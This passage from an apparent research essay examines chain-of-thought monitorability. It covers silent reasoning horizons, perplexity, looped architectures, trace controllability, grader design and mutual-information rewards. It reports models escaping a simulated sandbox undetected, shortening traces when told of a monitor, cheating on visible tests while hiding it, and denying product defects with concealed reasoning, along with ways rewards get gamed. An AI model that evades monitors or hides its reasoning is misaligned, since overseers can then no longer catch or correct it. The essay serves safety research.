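Human time is only a rough guide to how much reasoning a network needs, so Redwood Research uses a second scale. It gives each question to o3-mini eight times and records the fewest reasoning tokens used in any successful attempt. A question that o3-mini can solve in 50 tokens needs little written reasoning, even if it takes people a long time.

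On competition mathematics, ryan_greenblatt estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, and found that the horizon had been doubling every nine months. The human times were Opus 4.5's own guesses at how long a median AIME participant would take. AISI's results for GPT-6 Astra are far above that trend. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, says that Astra can solve problems without written working that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in AISI's tests managed problems that take about 6 minutes.

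At one doubling every nine months, going from 3.5 minutes to 40 would take more than two and a half years, but Astra came out within a year of Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because the two tests refer to different students. But AISI's own figures also show a nearly sevenfold rise from earlier models to Astra.

Astra's exact time horizon without chain of thought is very uncertain. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that the model scored at least 98% on ten of 37 benchmarks, while GPT-5.5 had done so on four. The estimate uses a logistic curve to find where success drops to half, and Astra failed too rarely to pin down that point. The baseline fit gives 7.2 hours, with a confidence interval that starts at 13 minutes and has no upper bound. Adding hypothetical benchmarks to stabilize the curve lowered one version of the estimate to 28 minutes, with an interval from 9.4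 minutes to 1.4 hours.

OpenAI's system card for Astra, its safety report on the model, adds that an early AISI estimate may have been too high because of contamination. If test problems were in the training data, the model could have remembered answers instead of working them out silently. The evidence for a large increase is good, but the 40-minute figure is for mathematics, and a long horizon there doesn't carry over to every task. Independent testers report that Astra still fails questions that chain several facts together, although a person could answer them in far less than half an hour.

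### Better prediction, less need to write

In its November 2026 study of the whole course of a model's development, OpenAI measured monitorability indirectly, through a model's capability without a trace and its controllability, meaning how well it follows instructions about what its trace contains. Lower perplexity in the base model and some architecture changes improved capability without a trace, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase controllability. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

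Perplexity measures how well a base model predicts text it hasn't seen:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln(probability given to each actual next token))

A model that always gave the right next token a probability of 25% would have a perplexity of 4, and a model that always gave it 50% would have a perplexity of 2. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured perplexity on held-out code for models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and one internal model.

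Pretraining plausibly explains the link with silent ability. A base model learns to predict text without making notes before each prediction. If a document gives the result of a calculation without the steps, the model can predict the result well only by remembering it or by working it out in a single pass. Pretraining therefore rewards unwritten computation directly, before any grader scores an answer.

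draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, compiled the evidence in December and found a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the finished model could do without a trace. The compilation asks every leading developer to publish the relationship, as OpenAI has done. Its headline numbers appear in Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary: about 25 minutes for OpenAI's internal model, with a range of 15 to 50, and hour-long tasks by 2027 if the trend holds. A check on 25 open models used perplexity on private code, documents and messages, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training.

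The 25-minute figure is lower than AISI's 40 minutes for Astra, although the internal model has better perplexity. The two horizons evidently come from different tasks or different estimates of human time, so comparing models within one set of tests is safer than comparing them across sets.

The correlation could also have other causes. Larger networks tend to predict text better, and they often have more layers, which would by itself lengthen the chain of silent steps. Perplexity is also hard to compare between developers because it depends on how a model divides text into tokens and on its training data (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Within OpenAI's own series, perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved greatly up to GPT-6.2. If perplexity were the main influence, most of the growth in silent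 ability at OpenAI should have come in that last stretch. Astra's jump fits this, but one company's series with a single big change can't separate the effect of perplexity from that of everything else that changed at the same time.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 open reasoning models. A general capability score rose by 6.9 points a year among models with equally good base models, as measured by perplexity, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. Perplexity therefore misses about half of the progress, which came from something other than better prediction, such as later training. The models were free to write out their reasoning in these tests, so the result doesn't show how much of that half they could achieve without writing. Ivanov got much the same result when measuring perplexity on web pages and other text, which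 answers the objection to OpenAI's figures that perplexity on code might overrate models trained on more code.

### Using the same layers twice

A developer can also let a model take more silent steps in a row by changing its architecture. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs its activations through the same layers more than once before it produces a token. Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that uses its 22 layers twice, so it computes like a 44-layer network but stores the weights of only 22. In the earlier illustration, running the 60 layers twice would allow 12 dependent steps per pass instead of six. The model could then finish the 30 moves in three passes and would no longer need to write down its position after the sixth and eighteenth moves.

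In September 2026, The Information reported that Astra has such a design. Fortune (2026) reports that this alarmed safety researchers, and that OpenAI replied that it had limited its use of the technique. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* relates the worry to hidden serial depth, the length of the longest chain of steps that produces no text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that this depth in the company's current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

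OpenAI attributes Astra's lower monitorability to its greater intelligence, and not to the loop or to any direct pressure on its traces. There are two reasons to doubt that this is the full explanation. Independent testers who gave models long series of simple dependent steps found that Astra's horizon was about four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and seven times GPT-4's. If its depth is at most double GPT-4's, depth alone can't account for that, but neither is it obvious why general intelligence would. (On some of these tests, Astra also seemed to predict the result by statistical tricks instead of following the steps.)

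The other reason is that, according to Barlark, OpenAI included Astra when it fitted its trend line relating perplexity to silent ability, which pulls the line towards Astra and makes the model look normal. When the December compilation fitted the line to earlier models only, Astra was about 6.6 standard deviations above it on one benchmark, and GPT-6.2 Astra was about 8 above it on another. Something besides perplexity very probably contributed. The loop is an obvious candidate, but contaminated test questions or a change in the training data would produce the same kind of gap. Only a comparison of otherwise identical models with and without the loop could show whether the loop is responsible.

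### Following instructions about the trace

Controllability measures whether a model can obey an instruction about its reasoning trace, not whether the model is deceitful. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced more than 13,000 tasks to measure it. Each task combines an ordinary benchmark problem with an instruction, such as to reason only in lower-case letters, to add a given word to every sentence, or to think about a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". The score is the share of traces that comply.

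The 13 models in the study scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions in 2.7% of its traces but in 61.9% of its final answers, so it understood the instructions. Models often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the rule but kept breaking it. Telling them someone was monitoring the trace raised the scores by at most 4 percentage points.

OpenAI took this as good news, because a model that can't avoid using a particular word probably can't reason about a forbidden plan without showing it. The inference is reasonable but indirect, because the instructions came from a user and the models had nothing to gain by obeying them. A model might also be better at leaving out one sort of content than at writing in lower case.

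Control also fell as problems got harder and as models reasoned for longer, which is when they needed the trace more. AISI found something similar when it asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but, as 凤凰网科技 reports, still had trouble keeping it up over traces of tens of thousands of words. AISI told the models explicitly to leave content out, and it gives no figures on how often they do so in ordinary use.

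### Does reinforcement learning raise or lower control?

The March study found that control fell during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI reported in November that reinforcement learning can increase it. Both findings can be true, since reinforcement learning might increase control in some cases and reduce it in others, but the March result no longer supports a general rule that it reduces control.

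The March evidence comes mainly from OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Its developers applied reinforcement learning on mathematics directly to a base model, and its controllability fell more than tenfold during training. The researchers also saw controllability fall in four families of models when they compared versions before and after reasoning training.

The November study concerns the development of much larger models, which train on many kinds of task and on text written by other models. OpenAI's results show that control has risen across its own releases. Short traces are easier to control, so the company compared only traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.5 Thinking complied in 1.7% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%.

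The mix of tasks may explain the difference. A reward for correct mathematics does not reinforce following instructions about style, so that ability may fade. Training on a broader mix usually includes tasks in which the final answer must satisfy the user's constraints, and the skill could spread to the reasoning trace because the same network writes both. Model-generated data might have a similar effect if it contains traces that follow instructions. Neither explanation has direct evidence, and the OpenAI releases also differ in size and base model, both of which matter. The March study found more control in larger models, and OpenAI acknowledged then that it did not know why control was low or whether it would stay low.

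Astra still seems able to control what its reasoning trace shows only when it can do the task without writing out the working. In OpenAI's tests, it could not hide the working for a hard mathematical side task inside unrelated reasoning. A monitor that saw the trace, the actions and the output, and was set up to look for irrelevant mathematics, caught it every time. Monitoring is therefore least informative when a task is easy enough to do silently and the model can leave it out of the trace, and both conditions have become more common.

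### Working that turns up elsewhere

A model with a short trace, or none, may still show its working elsewhere, and the best-documented place is the visible response. When Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with thinking switched off, its responses filled with the second thoughts that normally appear in a trace. A strict answer format encourages the opposite shift, from answer to trace.

Outside researchers can't always switch reasoning off, and when tested for the December compilation, some Claude models explained their answers when they were supposed to give only an answer. Barlark reports that the compilation left out any Claude model that did this on more than 10% of samples, and marked the explained answers from the remaining models wrong. This keeps visible reasoning from counting as silent ability, but it can also make a model's horizon look too short, since some of those answers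 might have been right without the explanation.

Code comments and tool calls can hold intermediate steps in the same way, because the model reads back every token it has written, whatever the token is for. A model writing a program for the cinema question might put "3 films, so 2 breaks" in a comment and use it to get the next line right. It might also send "3*55 + 2*10" to a calculator. A grader that only runs the program against tests ignores the comment, so the comment's only drawback is its length. But a comment isn't necessarily reasoning, because the model may have already settled the code and added the comment as documentation. To tell the difference, a researcher would have to change the comment as the model writes and see whether the code changes too.

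A monitor can read an agent's comments and tool calls even when there is no reasoning trace, because they are part of its actions. But actions alone are not always enough. AISI had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated actions.

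AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. If every other run was an attempt, undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The test measured what the model can do when told to, but the result suggests that reading the model's actions doesn't fully make up for a less revealing trace.

### What silent ability changes for a grader

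None of these studies compared a strict grader with a lenient one, so they can't show that strict graders caused models to work silently. Some of the evidence suggests other causes. Perplexity is a property of the base model, before any grader has scored its answers, and a loop is a design decision. The reinforcement learning in the November study is a closer match, but OpenAI links it to control over the trace, not to the format of the answer.

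How well a model can work silently changes what the same grader rewards. Suppose responses with written working are right 85% of the time, but 10% of them get no reward because they break the format or run out of tokens. Their average reward is 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765. Only 2% of responses without working fail for these reasons, and their accuracy follows the logistic curve above, with *k* equal to 1. The table compares two models, using AISI's figures of 6 and 40 minutes as their horizons. The other numbers are invented, and for simplicity responses with written working are equally accurate at every task length.

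| Human time for the task | Reward with written working | Bare answer, 6-minute horizon | Bare answer, 40-minute horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.765 | 0.735 | 0.933 |
| 10 minutes | 0.765 | 0.368 | 0.784 |
| 60 minutes | 0.765 | 0.089 | 0.392 |

Writing out the work is worthwhile for the first model on tasks longer than about 1.7 minutes, but for the second only on tasks longer than about 11 minutes. On a ten-minute task, the same grader that favours written reasoning for the first model slightly favours leaving it out for the second. It still strongly favours written reasoning on hour-long tasks.

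A developer who reuses an old grader and old training questions with a more capable model could therefore find that the model writes out less of its working. Harder questions or a more lenient format could remedy this. A smaller model that reasons for longer could also help, but would incur the monitorability tax.

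## How can answers be graded strictly without discouraging explanation?

Developers rarely publish enough about their graders for outsiders to tell whether the graders discourage explanation. Of six technical reports on open models from 2025, three describe a format reward. Four don't make clear whether preference training, which rewards the responses that people or a judge model prefer, also scored the reasoning trace.

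| Model | Disclosed pressure on format, length or the trace | Left unclear |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Format reward, language reward, and a harmlessness model that reads the trace | Whether a judge that filtered training examples saw their traces |
| MiniMax-M1 | Format reward, and a reward model that scores the trace | – |
| Llama Nemotron | Format reward | Whether preference training scored the trace |
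| Kimi K2 | Harsh length penalty | Whether preference training scored the trace |
| Qwen3 | Filtering of example traces | Whether preference training scored the trace |
| GLM-4.5 | Little that concerns the trace | Which rewards, if any, covered the trace |

DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model scored only the final answer, but its harmlessness reward model scored the reasoning trace as well. A model could therefore lose reward for discussing something dangerous in its trace, even if its answer was safe. MiniMax's reward model favoured long responses, and the company had to recalibrate it repeatedly as the model being trained learned to exploit this.

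Developers also shape traces before reinforcement learning begins by choosing which examples the model trains on. Alibaba removed traces that showed guesswork, contradicted their own answers or made no sense. This makes the examples easier to read, but a model that never sees an admitted guess may learn to guess without saying so.

Anthropic and OpenAI both present the trace as something to protect. Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 clarifying that it still did not train on the model's trace. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how such a policy can fail by mistake. Redwood Research warns that misleading traces could make deliberate misbehaviour look accidental, and that later models could inherit the problem if developers use those traces as examples. *Astra Is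 Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's release, suggests that these accidents may explain why Claude models used to control their traces better than OpenAI's did.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls preserving monitorability a core goal of the company's research. OpenAI is also looking for "training schemes which encourage monitorability without incentivizing obfuscation". Such schemes would go further than leaving the reasoning trace alone.

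### Four repairs to a strict grader

Suppose a model ends its response to the cinema question with "Three films have two breaks between them, so the programme lasts 165 + 20 = 185 minutes." A grader that requires an exact match with "185" would give this response no credit. A developer could change the grader or the required format in several ways so that the model can explain its answer and still get credit.

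The simplest method is to ask for a last line such as "Answer: 185" and grade only that line. The response then loses no reward for including the sentence about breaks. But if the grader accepts any marked line, a model can write both "Answer: 195" and "Answer: 185" and get the reward as long as one is correct, so the grader should reject responses with more than one marked line. This method also leaves the explanation unchecked. A response could argue for three breaks and still give 185 on the marked line, so the user would see a faulty explanation alongside the correct answer.

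Structured output divides a response into named fields, usually in JSON, a common text format for data. The model could put "two breaks, not three" in a "reasoning" field and 185 in an "answer" field. The reasoning field should come first so that the reasoning can affect the answer. Software can also block any token that would break the structure, which removes most parsing failures, whether or not the model explains its answer. However, an empty reasoning field may satisfy the format, and a long one can use up the token limit before the model reaches the answer field.

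A developer can also reward format separately, for example with 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format. This only helps if the program that checks correctness can find an answer in the wrong format. Take the earlier invented model whose trace makes it right 80% of the time, whether or not it explains its answer. Its explained answers parse 60% of the time and its bare ones 98%:

explained: 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.78

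bare: 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.818

Bare answers still score higher, but the gap is 0.038, an eighth of the 0.304 under the strict grader.

GRPO can cancel this benefit, just as it cancels the weight given to a length reward. Suppose all eight responses in a group are correct and four break the format. The strict grader gives rewards of 1 and 0, and the split reward gives 1 and 0.9. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are +1 and −1 in both cases. So on questions the model always gets right, a small format reward discourages format errors as strongly as a strict grader does. Dr. GRPO would give advantages of ±0.5 under the strict grader and ±0.05 under the split reward.

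The last repair sends a response to a model judge when the parser can't find an answer. The judge would recognise 185 in the example sentence. But a model may learn to break the format when its confidence in an answer is low. At the error rates that Gupta and Joshi report, a wrong answer gets no reward if it parses, but is rewarded about a third of the time if it doesn't. A safer design has the judge only copy out the final answer, without seeing the reference, and then a program compares the two.

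All four repairs reduce the penalty for explaining, but none rewards explanation. Prover-verifier games and translators can produce checkable solutions, but they require training more models. It takes fewer resources to make the explanation part of the task, by asking the model to state the number of breaks and checking that it did. Such tasks would resemble the instruction-following data that Xiong and colleagues found helpful for monitorability, although a model could learn to meet the requirement with a stock phrase.

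### Rewarding informative traces

A more ambitious approach rewards the trace for how much it reveals about the output. The usual measure is mutual information, which is how much reading the trace reduces uncertainty about the output, beyond what the prompt already tells the reader:

I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z)

Here X is the prompt, Z the trace, O the output and H the entropy, or uncertainty. Suppose that, given only the cinema question, the model is equally likely to answer 185 or 195. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.69. If each trace makes one answer 90% likely, knowing the trace reduces the entropy to 0.33, so the mutual information is about 0.37. If the traces look the same whichever answer follows, the mutual information is zero.

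Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, prove that some mutual information is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient. They consider a monitor that predicts a property Y of the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The most accuracy that an ideal monitor can gain from reading the trace is:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(2 × I(Y; Z | X))

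If the trace carries 0.02 units of information about cheating, the gain can't exceed 20 percentage points. If the trace carries no information about the output, it also carries none about any property of the output, so the gain is zero.

Mutual information isn't sufficient because the trace may be informative about the wrong thing. For example, it could reveal which variable names a program will use but not whether the program cheats. Real monitors may also be unable to interpret the trace, or may understand what the model will do but fail to recognise it as cheating.

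The theory also covers only properties of the output, not the reasons behind it.

To use mutual information as a reward, Anwar and colleagues compare responses in the same GRPO group. They ask how probable an output is after its own trace, compared with its average probability after all the traces in the group:

reward = (1 / output length) × ln(probability after its own trace / average probability after the group's traces)

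Suppose a group has four traces and one response gives the single-token answer 185. Its own trace and one other give 185 a probability of 90%, and the other two give it 10%. The average is 50%, so the reward is ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If all four traces gave 185 a probability of 90%, the reward would be zero, however clear the traces were. The reward therefore gives little guidance on questions that the model always answers the same way, and more when responses vary, as they often do in programming.

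Anwar and colleagues tested this reward on three tasks with loopholes. In one, a model could pass by writing a program that worked only for the two tests it had seen. In another, the grader accepted any negative number as the answer to a mathematics problem. In the third, the model had to produce a theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but the grader checked only that the statement compiled.

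On the mathematics and Lean tasks, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply even when the reward ignored the trace. The mathematics traces looked like honest attempts, but the answers exploited the loophole. Rewarding the model for traces that the monitor judged innocent made this worse. When the researchers added the mutual-information reward, the monitor stayed accurate on all three tasks. Cheating disappeared from the programming task, never emerged on the mathematics task and fell on the Lean task.

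The programming traces also became more complete. On the 0 to 4 scale used by Emmons and colleagues, coverage was 0.81 with the task reward alone and 2.60 with the monitor and mutual-information rewards added. Legibility was close to 4 throughout, so the traces produced with the task reward alone were easy to read but left out most of the reasoning.

### Repairing damaged traces

In October 2026, largely the same team turned this reward into a separate training stage in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026). They removed the task reward, used no labels or monitor, and capped the remaining reward at each group's 75th percentile so that training would concentrate on the less informative traces.

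A model could raise mutual information by inventing a private code, in which an ordinary phrase in the trace signals a particular output. To discourage this, the researchers penalized the model if its outputs moved too far from those the original model would have given after the same trace. The information reward applied only to the tokens of the trace, and the penalty only to those of the output.

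They tested the method on three kinds of damaged model. For the mildest damage, they trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces. On graduate-level science questions, its average score for coverage and legibility combined fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of this loss and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens. On AIME problems it recovered only 24%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary that the method restores most or all of the lost monitorability. Simply rewarding longer traces was also competitive here.

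The other two models had learned to hide misbehaviour. One was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor. The second was a version of GPT-OSS-120B that acted as a customer-support agent and denied product defects. It was trained on documents that described a monitor and the threat of a shutdown, and learned from them to conceal its reasoning, with no reinforcement learning on its traces.

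| | Programming model, before | After | Support agent, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that misbehave | 86.3% | 26.6% | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Misbehaviour the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% | 39.5% | 93.1% |
| All responses with uncaught misbehaviour | 85% | 17% | 34% | 2% |

The last row combines the first two, and for the support agent it covers only cases in which the product had a defect. Both models improve a lot, but neither is fully repaired. The monitor still misses more than 60% of the programming model's cheating, and the support agent still denies defects more often than it did before it was taught to conceal them, when it denied them in less than 1% of cases. Longer traces don't explain the gains. When the researchers rewarded the programming model for length until its traces were about equally long, the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating.

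Much of the improvement came from a change in behaviour, although nothing in the reward favoured honesty. The programming model had often described a general solution in its trace and then written code that worked only for the visible tests. A trace like that predicts the code poorly. After training, the model wrote more traces that the original model would already have followed with correct code, and the share of programs that also passed the hidden tests rose from 11.2% to 48.6%.

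The method also helped models that nobody had deliberately damaged. On three sets of harmful requests, a monitor read part of a trace and predicted whether the response would be safe. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe responses and its accuracy on unsafe ones, rose by 5 to 11 percentage points, even though the traces became shorter. There was weaker evidence that the traces influenced the answers more. On the science questions, the share of traces with at least one passage that clearly changed the answer's probability rose from 41.9% to at most 45.5%, an increase well within the margin of error.

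Anwar and colleagues have not yet shown that the gains survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion. Scoring every output after every trace in its group also requires a lot of compute for agents that take many steps. Because the method concerns the trace, it gives a model no particular reason to explain its answer to the user.

### Appearance and substance

Any reward on reasoning text may teach a model to write what looks right instead of how it reached its answer. Models penalized for unwanted content in their traces have left it out while continuing the behaviour. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* presents a framework for telling when this is likely. The danger is greatest when a reward on the text conflicts with what the model needs to write to do the task. In one experiment, a model tracking coin flips under a length penalty adopted abbreviations that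 made it unclear what it was reasoning about.

Leaving the trace ungraded doesn't remove the problem, since habits learned in the answer can carry over to the trace. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that this can happen even when the monitor used in training is given only outputs. The paper also finds that training can reinforce safe-looking traces because they can make a safe-looking output more likely.

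Mutual information may avoid the conflict because no monitor takes part in training, so the model has no particular monitor to evade and no forbidden words to avoid. A trace that states a plan to cheat can even receive a higher reward than one that omits it, because stating the plan makes the cheating output easier to predict.

This reply works fairly well against the simplest way of gaming the reward, copying the answer into the trace. When Anwar and colleagues deleted the copied answers and reran the monitors, the scores hardly changed. But in their earlier paper, when they told the model in the prompt that the grader rewarded predictable answers, the share of traces with at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1%, and the estimated mutual information rose by about a quarter. A model that infers how its grader works might do the same without being told.

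Private codes are harder to rule out. The model supplies the probabilities used in the reward, so a code that only the model can decode would score as well as plain English. The penalty on changed outputs discourages new codes but doesn't guarantee that none will appear. The evidence so far is reassuring. Three outside language models rated the repaired science traces higher than the compressed ones, and Anwar and colleagues found no meaningful increase in the model's ability to control its trace after accounting for length.

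The reply is weakest when a monitor needs to know why a model chose an answer. A trace can score well without mentioning a hint or a patient's sex, as with the sufficiency reward that Yu and colleagues tested. A developer who adds this reward would still need hint tests to find these omissions.

### What to measure during training

Average reward can rise while explanations disappear, so a developer needs to log other measurements too. With a strict grader, the most useful is the share of correct answers that fail to parse, measured separately for answers with and without explanations. A person or a model judge can estimate this share by reading a sample of rejected responses, as long as those verdicts don't affect the reward.

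Explanation length and trace length also need to be recorded separately, because their total can stay constant while reasoning moves from one to the other. Comparing trace length for right and wrong answers helps show whether a model is reasoning more or only writing more when it fails.

Monitorability needs to be tested separately, on questions outside the training data. Guan and colleagues have released most of OpenAI's test sets, with code for computing g-mean². Scores from small samples can be imprecise. If a monitor catches 80 of 100 influenced responses, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. If the monitor also correctly clears 90% of the other responses, g-mean² could be from about 0.65 to 0.79.

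The result can also depend on what the model is told about the test. OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to attack a decoy system while a monitor checked only its trace. When the prompt didn't mention the monitor, the monitor caught every successful attack. When it did, the model wrote much shorter traces and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks, although nobody had told the model to hide anything. A monitor that also had access to the model's actions caught every successful attack. Developers should therefore run the tests both with and without mentioning the monitor in the prompt.

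An invented log shows how the measurements work together:

| Measurement | Step 0 | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Correct explained answers that fail to parse | 15% | 14% |
| Correct bare answers that fail to parse | 2% | 2% |
| Average explanation | 40 words | 9 words |
| Average trace | 900 tokens | 1,050 tokens |
| g-mean² | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The reward has risen and the trace looks healthy, but users now get much less explanation. The grader is a likely cause, given the large difference in parsing failures. To check, the developer could fix the parser and repeat the run from the step 0 model with everything else unchanged. Continuing from step 300 would be a worse test because the model writes few full explanations by then.
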